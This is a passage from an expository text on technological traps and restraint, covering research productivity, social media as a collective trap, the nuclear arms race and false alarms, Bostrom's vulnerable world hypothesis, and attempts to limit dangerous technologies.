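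The figure of 18 is also uncertain. Semiconductors made up 75 per cent of Intel's patents in 1970 but only 8 per cent by 2010, so much of its later research had little to do with Moore's law. Bloom and colleagues found only an eightfold increase in effort when they allowed for such changes across the industry. Guzey and colleagues eliminate the rest of the increase by assuming, among other things, that chip research lost its most talented people to software. They consider it implausible that the required effort stayed constant, and mean only to show how much the estimate leaves out. The measure of effort already allows for some loss of talent, because it gives less weight to researchers who earn less.

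The result for the whole economy is more doubtful. Guzey and colleagues point out that American total factor productivity fell by about 2 per cent between 1973 and 1982, even though the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000 and crop yields rose by 16 per cent. Recessions, regulation and poor management can lower productivity without making discoveries harder.

Researchers have therefore recently tried to measure invention separately from growth. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed US firms' patents over 45 years. Patents per unit of research rose on average, and firms with faster patent growth still had faster productivity growth. The decline was in the part of firms' growth that patents did not explain. According to the magazine Asterisk, an earlier version of the study found that patents per research dollar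 had risen by 50 per cent since 1977, though with a wide margin of error. Breakthrough patents, which differ from earlier patents but resemble later ones, had tripled per dollar.

Patents are also an imperfect measure, since a company may file more of them to protect itself from lawsuits. But if the study is right, the obstacle may be that markets no longer reward the most productive firms, and adding more researchers, human or AI, would do less for growth. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) offer another explanation in *The rising returns to R&D*. They find that research in US manufacturing has become more effective, but because rivals' research has too, each innovation becomes obsolete sooner.

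These studies weaken the case that ideas in general are getting harder to find, but they affect the result for chips much less, because the number of transistors on a chip doesn't depend on how well markets work.

### What the extra computing power is worth

Transistor counts and productivity figures don't measure how much people gain from computers. Guzey and colleagues cite research on Wikipedia, which is free and has more than 60 times as many articles as the Encyclopaedia Britannica had. Britannica stopped printing in 2012. Measured output no longer includes sales of that expensive printed encyclopedia and includes almost nothing for Wikipedia, even though far more people can now look things up.

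Transistor counts, by contrast, overstate the improvement in people's lives. Having three million times as many transistors did not improve anyone's life by the same factor, and software often uses up the added speed. Some uses needed much faster chips, such as detailed medical scans and the video calls that help people like Clancy work from home. Other uses stopped benefiting long ago. For example, a word processor in 1995 could already keep up with the fastest typist.

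## Social media: why people stay and how it affects them

Cheap chips gave most people a phone with a camera and an internet connection, and social media became one of the main uses of both. Platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok show people posts mostly from other users, selected for each person by software. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the platforms had 5.24 billion active users in late 2025 and that a typical user spent more than two hours a day on them. Yet many users wish the platforms did not exist, and in one experiment they offered money to be rid of them for a month. This conflicts with economists' normal assumption that people benefit from a product they use so much.

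### Friends, data and habits

A product has network effects if it becomes more useful as more people use it. A messaging app with one user is useless. Ten users can form 45 pairs and twenty can form 190, so each newcomer gives other people another reason to join. This positive feedback can make a platform grow very fast, but it weakens as fewer potential users remain. It is also limited because most people care more about a few dozen friends than about millions of strangers.

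Data on attention create another loop. An app records how long each person watches a video and which ones they skip, and the company uses these records to predict what will keep them watching. Better predictions lead to more viewing, which produces more records and more advertising income to pay for engineers. The returns diminish here too, since halving the random error in an average takes four times as much data, and the hours in a day limit how much each person can watch. The records also measure what holds people's attention, and people may not be glad to have watched it.

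*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports that many people say they spend more time on social media than they would like. The three economists estimate that addiction accounts for about a third of social media use, according to the Hamilton Project's *Event recap—Understanding the costs of social media* (2026). In an experiment published in 2022, they paid people to use social media less for a few weeks. These people continued to use it less after the payments stopped, which suggests that their use was partly habit. People also cut their use when they could set limits on their own future screen time. Even someone with perfect self-control may feel unable to leave if all their friends are on the platform.

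### A trap for two people

Suppose Ana and Ben each decide whether to use an app. The table shows how much better or worse off each would be than if the app did not exist, with Ana's result first.

| | Ben uses it | Ben does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana uses it** | −2, −2 | +1, −5 |
| **Ana does not** | −5, +1 | 0, 0 |

If Ben uses the app, Ana loses 2 by joining him and 5 by staying out, because she would miss his jokes and invitations, so she joins. If Ben does not use it, she also joins, because she gains 1 by watching videos on her own. Ben reasons in the same way, so both end up at −2, although both would prefer the app not to exist. This collective trap resembles Illich's account of the car, in which other people's driving makes walking impractical.

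The trap is harder to escape if the app is still worth using alone. With a payoff of +1 for using it alone, Ana and Ben are each tempted to go back as soon as the other leaves, so a promise to leave together would need some kind of enforcement. If the payoff were −1, because the app is dull without the other person, neither would want to return once both had left, and the promise would hold.

A trap can also develop gradually. The first users may be people who enjoy the app. As their number grows, staying off it becomes more unpleasant for everyone else, until even people who would never have wanted the app join.

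### The price of leaving alone and together

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested whether such a trap exists among American college students. They asked 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users to put a price on giving up their accounts for four weeks. Each student chose repeatedly between keeping the account and giving it up for a given sum, until the researchers knew the student's lowest acceptable price to within $20. A computer would draw a payment at random, and a student could receive it only if it was above that price. Students did best to answer honestly, because exaggerating could not raise the payment and might make them miss a deal they wanted.

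The researchers then described a mass departure that would take place if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at a university. They asked each student to name a price for leaving if all the other participants had been offered money to leave. Finally, they asked how much money students would demand, or give up, to have every participant, including themselves, leave together.

| Situation | TikTok users, average | Instagram users, average |
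|---|---|---|
| Leaving while everyone else stays | wanted $55 | wanted $47 |
| Leaving after other participants have had an offer to leave | wanted $39 | wanted $37 |
| All participants leaving together | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

About 60 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users put a negative value on the platform's existence. TikTok's value to students fell from $55 to $39 when fewer others used it, and this fall is a measure of network effects. Because $39 is still well above zero, many students would be tempted to return after leaving together, as Ana is when the app is worth +1 to her alone. Part of the temptation would come from people outside the university, since the students estimated that about 40 per cent of their mutual friends on Instagram were not college students.

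Economists usually measure the benefit of a product by asking what people would need to be paid to give it up while everyone else keeps it. By this measure, TikTok is worth $55 to the average user. But the comparison is with being left out, which is itself partly a result of the app. The relationship is

value of using it = value of its existence − welfare of staying out

The average TikTok user is $24 worse off with everyone on the app than if the whole group left, but would be $79 worse off as the only one to leave. The usual measure counts avoiding that $79 loss as a benefit of the app, so it gives a value of $55 (−24 − (−79) = 55).

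The usual measure also gives non-users a score of zero, because they have nothing to give up. When Bursztyn and colleagues included 336 students who did not use TikTok, the average amount students would pay to remove it from campus rose from $24 to $43, which implies that non-users would pay about $64. Non-users made up almost half the sample but about a third of the students who began the survey, partly because many users declined to take part. If non-users were a third of the sample, the average would be closer to $37.

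These sums are uncertain for other reasons. The recruitment company's panel included only about 7 per cent of undergraduates at the colleges in the study, so the mass departure was never likely to happen, but students gave the Instagram version a 45 per cent chance on average. Those who considered it more likely put an even lower value on Instagram's existence, so disbelief probably did not cause the result. Students also answered during the summer holidays, when they could not easily meet in person, which may have made the platforms more valuable to them.

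The less formal answers also do not match the prices very well. Bursztyn and colleagues report that only 33 per cent of TikTok users said they would prefer to live in a world without it, about half the share who gave it a negative value in the pricing task. Among Instagram users who took part in the pricing, 57 per cent preferred a world without it, which is higher than the share who gave it a negative value. More than half of Instagram users had refused to take part, and 39 per cent of those who refused also preferred a world without it. The combined share is about 47 per cent, which is high for a product people use every day. By comparison, only 5 per cent of students wanted a world without map apps.

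Social pressure may have similar effects in other markets. In an early draft of the study, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) reported that 44 per cent of people who had bought luxury brands would prefer a world without them, and that 91 per cent of iPhone owners would prefer Apple to release a new model every other year instead of every year. The questions were hypothetical, and some iPhone owners may simply have wanted their present phone to stay fashionable for longer.

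In a trap, a company can attract users without improving its product, by making life worse for people who don't use it. For example, it can hide posts from anyone without an account. Bursztyn and colleagues therefore think regulators should look first at features that harm non-users.

### What users get from it

The same experiment gives reasons to take the benefits seriously. Bursztyn and colleagues found that 54 per cent of Instagram users did not put a negative value on the platform's existence. They also asked users who wanted Instagram or TikTok gone why they stayed. The most common reason was fear of missing out, given by 76 per cent for Instagram and 40 per cent for TikTok, but these users also mentioned entertainment and information.

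Teenagers report benefits too. In a survey that the Pew Research Center published in 2025, 74 per cent of American teenagers said social media made them feel more connected to their friends' lives, and 63 per cent said it gave them a place to show their creative side. Almost half thought social media was mostly bad for people their age, but only 14 per cent thought it was bad for them personally. Some may underestimate the harm to themselves, or they may have learned about the harm to others mainly from the news.

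### Trials of leaving

The amount people would pay to be without an app does not measure how they feel after leaving it. In a trial published in 2020, Hunt Allcott and colleagues recruited 1,661 American Facebook users who were willing to leave for about $100, and paid a random group of them to stay off Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 elections. This freed about an hour a day. Those who left were slightly happier and less anxious, but knew less about the news. Nine weeks after the trial ended, only 5 per cent still had their accounts deactivated, although the group as a whole used Facebook less than before.

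Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues ran a much larger trial before the 2020 presidential election, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025). They paid a random 27 per cent of participants $150 to stay off for six weeks. They paid the others $25 to stay off for just the first week, so that everyone experienced leaving. At the end, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

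| What people gave up | Participants | Time off | Improvement, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | 1,661 | 4 weeks | 0.09 |
| Facebook, 2020 | 19,857 | 6 weeks, compared with 1 | 0.060 |
| Instagram, 2020 | 15,585 | 6 weeks, compared with 1 | 0.041 |

An improvement of 0.06 standard deviations would move a person from the middle of the distribution to about the 52nd percentile. Psychological treatments improve emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations on average, according to a review that Allcott and colleagues cite. The Instagram result is less certain than the Facebook one because it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the 61 outcomes they had tested. Meta, which owns both platforms, reactivated the accounts automatically at the end, so the trial did not measure how many people would choose to return.

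The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) concluded that the study found little evidence of harm, and noted that eight of the study's 27 authors worked for Meta. The company could not block publication, and the academics had the final say over the analysis. A small effect was also likely because the trial mostly compared one app with another. People who left Instagram spent all the time they freed on other smartphone apps, and those who left Facebook spent most of it that way.

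Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues made such switching harder in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention* (2025). They asked 467 adults to install an app that blocked all internet access on their phones for two weeks but allowed calls and texts. According to AARP, participants spent more time meeting people, exercising and being outdoors, and their attention improved as much as if they had become ten years younger. The blog post *Blocking internet Smartphones for a month proven to increase cognitive well-being* (2025) quotes the paper's estimate that symptoms of depression improved with an effect size of 0.56, which is larger than the average for antidepressants.

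This number cannot be compared directly with those in the table, because it is the average improvement divided by the spread of people's changes, not by the spread of their scores. If people's scores before and after had a correlation of 0.7, the equivalent would be about 0.43, still several times the effect of leaving Facebook. The comparison with antidepressants also favors phone blocking, because drug trials give the control group a placebo, while people who block their phones know they have done so and may expect to feel better.

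A widely repeated result of the trial is that 91 per cent of participants improved on at least one of three outcomes: well-being, mental health and attention. This is much less impressive than it sounds, because 87.5 per cent would have improved on at least one if each score had been equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others.

Only 57 per cent of participants installed the app, and only a quarter lasted the full two weeks, according to McCombs School of Business' *To Be Happier, Take a Vacation … From Your Smartphone*. Ferdinand notes that people who kept the block for at least ten days already had better mental health than the others before the trial, so their results may not apply to people who are struggling. But people who complied only partly also improved, though less, according to Healio's *Blocking internet on mobile devices improves well-being, mental health* (2025).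 Giving up the phone altogether may be unnecessary. In a German trial described in *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?*, people either gave up their phones for a week or used them an hour less a day. Four months later, the benefits were larger and more stable among those who had only cut down.

In all these trials, people left while their friends stayed. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) examined what people might do if everyone left together. In January 2025, when the United States was about to ban TikTok, the researchers asked 900 young users to put a price on other apps. When users imagined that only they left TikTok, about as many valued the messaging app Snapchat less as valued it more. When they imagined a national ban, the share who valued Snapchat more was 15 percentage points larger than the share who valued it less,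 partly because they expected their friends to move there.

The same researchers studied more than 800 University of Chicago students who agreed to limit Instagram and TikTok to an hour a day for two weeks. For every ten minutes they cut, the students spent 8.6 more minutes on other social apps. The study had no control group, so something else may have caused part of the rise. But if people move together from one platform to another, banning a single app could recreate the trap on a different one.

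### The dispute over adolescents

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media caused much of the rise in depression and anxiety among teenagers since about 2010, especially among girls. In American surveys, the share of teenage girls who had experienced major depression in the past year rose from about 12 per cent in 2010 to 29 per cent in 2021. Haidt thinks phones replaced sleep and face-to-face play, broke up attention and exposed girls to constant comparison. He also describes a collective trap in which a child without a phone is isolated if all the others have one. He therefore wants parents, schools and governments to act together to keep children off social media until they are 16.

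Candice Odgers, a psychologist who studies adolescents, objected in a review for *Nature* that two trends can coincide without one causing the other. She wrote that researchers had looked for large effects in hundreds of studies and had mostly found small or mixed ones. Teenagers who are already depressed may also turn to social media more. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in their well-being.

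That percentage corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06, the square root of 0.004. Haidt and his colleague Jean Twenge replied that Orben and Przybylski had combined girls with boys and social media with television. For girls and social media alone, they put the correlation at about 0.15 to 0.2, which would explain 2 to 4 per cent of the variation. Neither figure shows what causes what. Allcott and colleagues compared the results of their 2020 trial with the estimates that standard methods without random assignment gave on the same data. Those estimates were wrong in unpredictable directions, so a correlation may exaggerate or hide the harm.

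Randomised trials avoid this problem, but the trials above cannot settle the dispute. They studied adults, while Haidt's claim is about children who have social media throughout puberty. Six weeks without Instagram at 30 will not restore the sleep and friendships a girl lost between the ages of 11 and 15. The trials also removed one person from the network at a time. Someone who leaves alone may feel better for avoiding the app but worse for missing out, so the trials can understate the benefit of a change that affects a whole class. Averages can also hide large differences between people. An average gain of 0.04 could mean that everyone gains a little, or that one person in ten gains 0.4 and the rest gain nothing. The Instagram effect seemed larger among women aged 18 to 24, but the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance.

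These limits do not show that Haidt is right. Allcott and colleagues cite an index of young people's emotional state that worsened by 0.37 standard deviations between 2008 and 2022, about nine times the effect of leaving Instagram. Social media could account for most of that decline only if it affects adolescents, or whole groups, far more than leaving one platform affected the adults in these trials.

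The best evidence on whole communities comes from Facebook's early years. Facebook opened to one American college after another in 2004 and 2005, and in 2022 Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin found that students' mental health worsened after it arrived. Their estimate covers all students at a college, including those who did not join. But the finding may not apply to the children in Haidt's argument, who are younger, or to today's platforms, because Facebook had no news feed then.

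### Australia's age limit

On 10 December 2025, Australia became the first country to try a national solution to the trap, by requiring major platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent children under 16 from having accounts. The internet regulator, eSafety, compared survey answers from before the law with answers from three months after it took effect. The results below come from Anadolu's *Australia sees small drop in youth social media account ownership* (2026) and tportal's *Australski eksperiment podbacio*, a Croatian news report.

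| Children under 16 | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used social media, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Used it at least daily | about 60% | about 58% |

About a fifth of the accounts were gone, but most children who had an account before the law kept it or opened another. About half of those who kept their accounts said the platform had never checked their age. Many other children used social media without an account of their own, so closing accounts could affect them only indirectly.

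A smaller study followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 over the same period. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that more than 85 per cent of those under 16 kept using the restricted platforms, and that 15 to 19 per cent of adolescents used fake accounts. Daily use fell slightly among those aged 14 and 15, but rose among those over 16, whom the law did not affect. If use would also have risen in the younger group without the law, comparing their use before and after it understates its effect. But with so few participants, the difference between the groups may be due to chance.

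eSafety found almost no change in sport, music or time with friends and family. More than 65 per cent of children said the law had made no difference to their lives, according to enikos.gr's *Αυστραλία*, a Greek report on the evaluation, though their use of messaging and gaming platforms had risen. Their use of AI chatbots had not changed significantly, as Holt (2026), in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*, notes.

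Fewer children reported a fear of missing out, as one would expect if the pressure to stay had begun to ease. But four in five still used social media, so a child who obeyed the law left while most others stayed. The first results therefore show more about how well the age limit was enforced than about how a childhood without social media affects children. The Straits Times' *Australia defends teen social media ban after study shows most still online* reports that a government minister compared the law to the minimum drinking age, which young people also break. The government plans to double the maximum penalty for platforms that fail to comply, and researchers will keep tracking the law's effects in a two-year evaluation.

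## Nuclear weapons: an arms race and attempts at restraint

Governments can also fall into collective traps, and no higher authority can limit them. In a nuclear arms race, each state builds weapons because its rival has them, which gives the rival a reason to build more. This loop had produced about 70,000 warheads worldwide by 1986. It also created a danger that statistics on health and income don't measure.

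### How rivals' arsenals grow

Political scientists speak of a security dilemma when a weapon that makes one state feel safer makes its rival feel less safe. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker, turned this into equations in the 1930s. For two similar states, they are

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = kx − ay + g

Here x and y are the two arsenals, k is how strongly each state reacts to the other's weapons, a is how strongly expense holds each state back, and g is the grievances and ambitions that would make a state arm whatever its rival did. Suppose both states have 100 weapons and g is zero. If k is 0.3 and a is 0.2, each state adds 30 weapons a year in response to its rival and forgoes 20 because of cost, so both arsenals grow by 10 per cent a year without limit. If k is 0.2, a is 0.3 and g is 10, both stay at 100. The race therefore accelerates only when fear of the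 rival outweighs expense, and even then growth is exponential, not hyperbolic.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union or Russia | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1950 | 299 | about 5 | about 300 |
| 1967 | 31,255 | about 8,000 | about 40,000 |
| 1986 | about 23,000 | 40,000 or more | about 70,300 |
| 2026 | 5,042 | 5,420 | 12,187 |

The American figures up to 1986 come from declassified US government records, and the early Soviet figures are estimates. The world peak and the figures for 2026, which include retired warheads, come from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). Counts are a rough guide to danger because warheads differ greatly in destructive power (Our World in Data, *Estimated share of nuclear warhead stockpiles*, 2026).

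Richardson's equations fit this history only loosely. The American arsenal grew by about 31 per cent a year between 1950 and 1967, when the Soviet one was far smaller, and then shrank while the Soviet one kept growing. Rivalry between the American army, navy and air force explains part of the early rise, and mistaken beliefs about Soviet forces explain some of it too. In the late 1950s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, but satellite photographs in 1961 revealed only a handful. By then the United States was building its own in large numbers.

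The rivalry also drove invention. When the Soviet Union built missile defences around Moscow, American engineers put several warheads on each missile to overwhelm those defences. Soviet engineers then did the same. Because each missile now carried several warheads, both sides had a stronger incentive to strike first and destroy the other's missiles on the ground.

The same feedback can shrink arsenals. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that he would withdraw most short-range nuclear weapons from bases abroad and from ships, without waiting for a treaty. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. Kristensen and colleagues note that most of the fall in warheads since 1986 happened in the 1990s, just after the Cold War, when the two sides had less reason to fear each other. They also note that officials often credit the fall to recent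 treaties.

### After New START

The total number of nuclear warheads in the world is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that 9,745 warheads were available for use in January 2026, about 130 more than a year earlier. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on missiles kept on high alert. *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, 2026) reports that the number of usable warheads rose in 2025 for the ninth year in a row.

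New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals, ended on 5 February 2026. The United States and Russia signed it in 2010, and it capped each side's deployed long-range weapons at 1,550 (Drozdenko, 2026, *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now*). Russia had offered to keep to the limits for another year, without inspections. President Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Russia's foreign minister then promised to respect the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. This is Richardson's loop in a steady state, with each side's restraint depending on the other's.

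Such a promise is fragile when neither side can check it. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that even while the treaty was in force, an American report found that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. The treaty required both governments to declare their deployed forces, and Kristensen and Korda warn that its end has removed this source of public data. A government that can't count its rival's warheads may assume the worst, as American officials did in the 1950s.

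China makes a new agreement harder. Its arsenal grew from about 600 warheads to 620 during 2025, and it now has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, though far fewer warheads. American officials want China in any new treaty, but China has long said that the two larger powers must make deep cuts first. If the United States builds enough weapons to match Russia and China together, Russia will have a reason to build more too.

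On 19 November 2026, the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks. They repeated Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's 1985 statement that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody must ever fight one. Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that the presidents set out no steps towards limits, and Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) adds that they gave no timetable. Trump said China had asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons if China stopped building, which he said would be hard for him to do.

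Smaller measures may be easier. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests that the United States, Russia and China could all warn one another before test launches, as Russia already does with each of the other two. It also suggests that each country voluntarily limit itself to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, which China could accept without giving up anything it is likely to build.

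High costs and engineering problems also restrain the arms race. Kristensen and Korda report that the next American land-based missile is at least four years late and about 81 per cent over its original budget. Russia's new heavy missile is more than eight years late and has failed most of its test launches. These delays slow the replacement of old weapons, but those weapons remain in service and can still destroy cities.

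### The false alarm of 3 June 1980

The most famous false alarm happened in 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was a mistake. Much of that story relies on what Petrov remembered years later. An American false alarm in 1980 is better documented, because two senators and congressional auditors investigated it within a year.

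At about 2.26 in the morning on 3 June, a screen at Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The staff telephoned the warning centre in Colorado, where officers had no sign of an attack. Strategic Air Command still ordered its bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines.

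The screen cleared, then showed Soviet missiles launched from land. Next, a screen at the Pentagon showed missiles launched from submarines. Officers at the three command centres conferred and checked the satellite and radar data, which showed no missiles. They concluded there was no attack, and the bomber crews shut down their engines but stayed on board. In Hawaii, the flying command post for American forces in the Pacific had already taken off.

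The fault recurred three days later, and engineers traced it to a chip that cost 46 cents. The computer in Colorado constantly tested its communication lines by sending messages in the same form as a real warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. The failing chip changed some of the zeros to twos. No program compared the outgoing messages with the data from the sensors.

The danger of war here is easy to exaggerate, because nobody prepared to fire a missile and the officers found the mistake within minutes by checking independent evidence. But they had little time, since a missile from a nearby submarine could have arrived in about ten minutes. They were also lucky that it was a quiet night. During a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962, they would have been more likely to believe what was on their screens, and Soviet commanders might have reacted to the American bombers starting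 up.

### A risk that averages leave out

The alarm had no effect on American wages, life expectancy or life satisfaction in 1980. Such statistics record what happened to people, so a catastrophe that nearly happened counts the same as one that was never possible. The harm from pollution and overwork eventually appears in these statistics, but the risk of nuclear war would appear only after a war, when there might be nobody to collect them.

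Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent every year. The chance of getting through 100 years without one is then 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. People in a world that gets through might grow healthier, richer and more satisfied every year, so their historical records could show a century of improvement even though the odds of surviving it were almost two to one against.

Life expectancy shows how large the omission can be. If a baby would otherwise live for exactly 73 years, but each year brings a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone, the baby's expected lifespan is only about 52 years. The official figure would still be 73, because statisticians calculate it from deaths that have already occurred.

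A 1 per cent risk is an assumption, and most experts doubt that even a large nuclear war would kill everyone. In 2008, the cryptographer Martin Hellman estimated the yearly chance of nuclear war from one cause, a crisis like the one over Cuba, at between 0.02 and 0.5 per cent. The range is wide because he multiplied several guesses about how often crises occur and escalate. History can't narrow the range much. The United States and Russia have both had nuclear weapons for 77 years without using them on each other. The chance of avoiding nuclear war for that long is 93 per cent if the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent, 46 per cent if it is 1 per cent and 0.03 per cent if it is 10 per cent. So a yearly risk of 10 per cent is very unlikely, but the record is only weak evidence for 0.1 per cent over 1 per cent.

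Defenders of nuclear weapons reply that the weapons have prevented another world war, a benefit that averages of welfare also can't show. The Second World War killed roughly 70 million people. If nuclear weapons prevent one war of that size every 50 years, they save 1.4 million lives a year on average. A 1 per cent yearly chance of a nuclear war that kills a billion people amounts to an average of 10 million deaths a year. On these assumptions, the weapons save more lives than they take only if the yearly chance of such a war is below 0.14 per cent, and nobody knows whether it is.

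The arms race has already harmed some people. The two bombs dropped on Japan in 1945 killed more than 100,000 people by the end of that year. Later tests exposed people in the Marshall Islands, Kazakhstan and elsewhere to radioactive fallout, usually without their consent. These losses barely affect national averages in the countries that ran the tests.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Nuclear weapons are hard to make because producing the necessary uranium or plutonium requires large plants, which few governments and hardly anyone else can build. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would have happened if physicists in the 1930s had found a way to make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. They could not have known in advance that such a bomb was impossible. If it had been possible, governments might have had to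 ban simple materials or watch everyone, and some cities would probably have been destroyed anyway.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from committing crimes, no authority can reliably stop states from harming one another, and people's motives vary so much that almost any act will appeal to somebody. He defines devastation as a loss at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people.

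The danger could come from individuals or from states. Suppose one person in ten million would use a weapon that could kill a whole city. If only 10,000 people can make it, there is about one chance in a thousand that any of them would use it. If a billion people can make it, about a hundred would use it. Bostrom also describes weapons that would give an advantage to whichever state struck first, and activities like burning coal that do serious harm only because many people take part.

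He discusses four remedies: restricting dangerous research, changing the range of people's motives, much stronger policing and effective global government. He doubts that the first two could be enough alone. A total halt to technology would cause great losses and be almost impossible to enforce, although governments could delay dangerous inventions and speed up protective ones. A change of motives would have to reach nearly everyone, since a few exceptions could be fatal. To illustrate stronger policing, he imagines everyone wearing a device that constantly records sound and video for computers and officials to check. He estimates that this would cost less than 1 per cent of world output.

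Such a system could itself cause a catastrophe. A government that could watch everyone all the time could make itself impossible to remove, and a permanent global tyranny would be an existential risk too. Bostrom accepts this and doesn't recommend building the system now. He argues only that the danger from black balls is a reason in its favour, which people must weigh against its dangers.

Another objection is that the hypothesis is very hard to test. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, but that is weak evidence about the rest of the urn. The image of an urn also leaves out defences. People who invent a new disease may also learn how to make a vaccine for it, and richer societies can afford better protection. Attack probably has the advantage with some technologies and defence with others. A single case in which defence comes too late would be enough to make the hypothesis true,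 so examples of successful defence can weaken it but can't refute it.

### Technique and competition

Bostrom's first remedy assumes that people can choose which technologies to develop. Jacques Ellul argued that they have little choice. He used the word "technique" for every method people use to get a result as efficiently as possible, including office procedures and advertising as well as machines. According to *Technique and Control*, he described technique as self-augmenting, because each advance depends on earlier ones and makes others possible. New methods also create problems, such as traffic jams and pollution, for which people seek technical solutions. Ellul wrote that technology "ultimately depends only on itself, it maps its own route".

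He thought people adapt to the system as well. Schools train them for the jobs it needs, entertainment makes dull work bearable, and propaganda makes the results seem desirable. Those who might object have therefore already learned to value efficiency.

Ellul's account explains well why problems with technology often lead to more technology, but it is weaker on who decides what to develop. *Technique and Control* notes that he played down the role of governments and companies. The American army paid for one of the first electronic computers because it needed to calculate the paths of shells, and the US Defense Department paid for the network that became the internet. Officials chose to fund these projects and could have funded others instead.

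According to a related argument, officials do have a choice, but societies that don't keep up with their rivals lose out to them. In *The Parable of the Tribes* (1984), Andrew Schmookler imagined several peaceful tribes, one of which becomes aggressive. It may destroy or conquer its neighbours, or they may flee or build up their own power. In every case, the aggressive way of life spreads, even if only one tribe wanted it. Farming may have spread similarly, as groups that kept foraging lost land to more numerous farmers.

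Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician who killed three people and injured 23 with bombs between 1978 and 1995, made a stronger version of this argument in *Anti-Tech Revolution* (2016). He claimed that states, companies and other organisations that seek power now, regardless of later harm, will eliminate those that hold back. He concluded that nobody can steer technological society and that only its collapse would prevent disaster. His crimes don't make the argument false, and others have made the same point about competition without drawing his conclusion.

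The argument works only if holding back is a serious disadvantage, rivals can go ahead without being stopped, and the loss comes before people can agree on rules. Competition need not eliminate those who comply with a ban if complying is only a small disadvantage or if everyone can see who breaks it.

### Four attempts to hold back

Four cases test these conditions.

| Case | What people gave up | How visible cheating is | Substitute |
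|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear non-proliferation | A powerful deterrent | Fairly visible, with some failures | Protection by an ally, for some states |
| Ozone-destroying chemicals | Cheap, safe coolants and propellants | Visible in the air, but only after a delay | Yes, at moderate cost |
| Heritable genome editing | A possible way to prevent some inherited diseases | Hard to see until someone reveals it | Yes, for most couples |
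| Mirror life | A scientific goal and possible uses in medicine | Would probably be hard to see | Yes, for many of the uses |

Non-proliferation is the hardest test of restraint, because nuclear weapons offer a large military advantage. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but sixty years later nine countries do. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, nearly all other states have promised not to build nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan ended programmes that might have led to weapons.

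Competition between states has limited nuclear restraint but not prevented it. Inspectors can visit declared reactors and plants, and instruments around the world detect underground explosions. But Iraq hid much of its programme until its defeat in 1991, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Many of the states that held back could rely on American or Soviet protection, so they gave up less than it seems. Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on its territory in the 1990s in return for security assurances, and Russia later invaded it. Ukraine never had full control of those weapons, but other governments may still conclude that restraint is dangerous. The treaty also obliges the main nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament, but it has done little to make them disarm.

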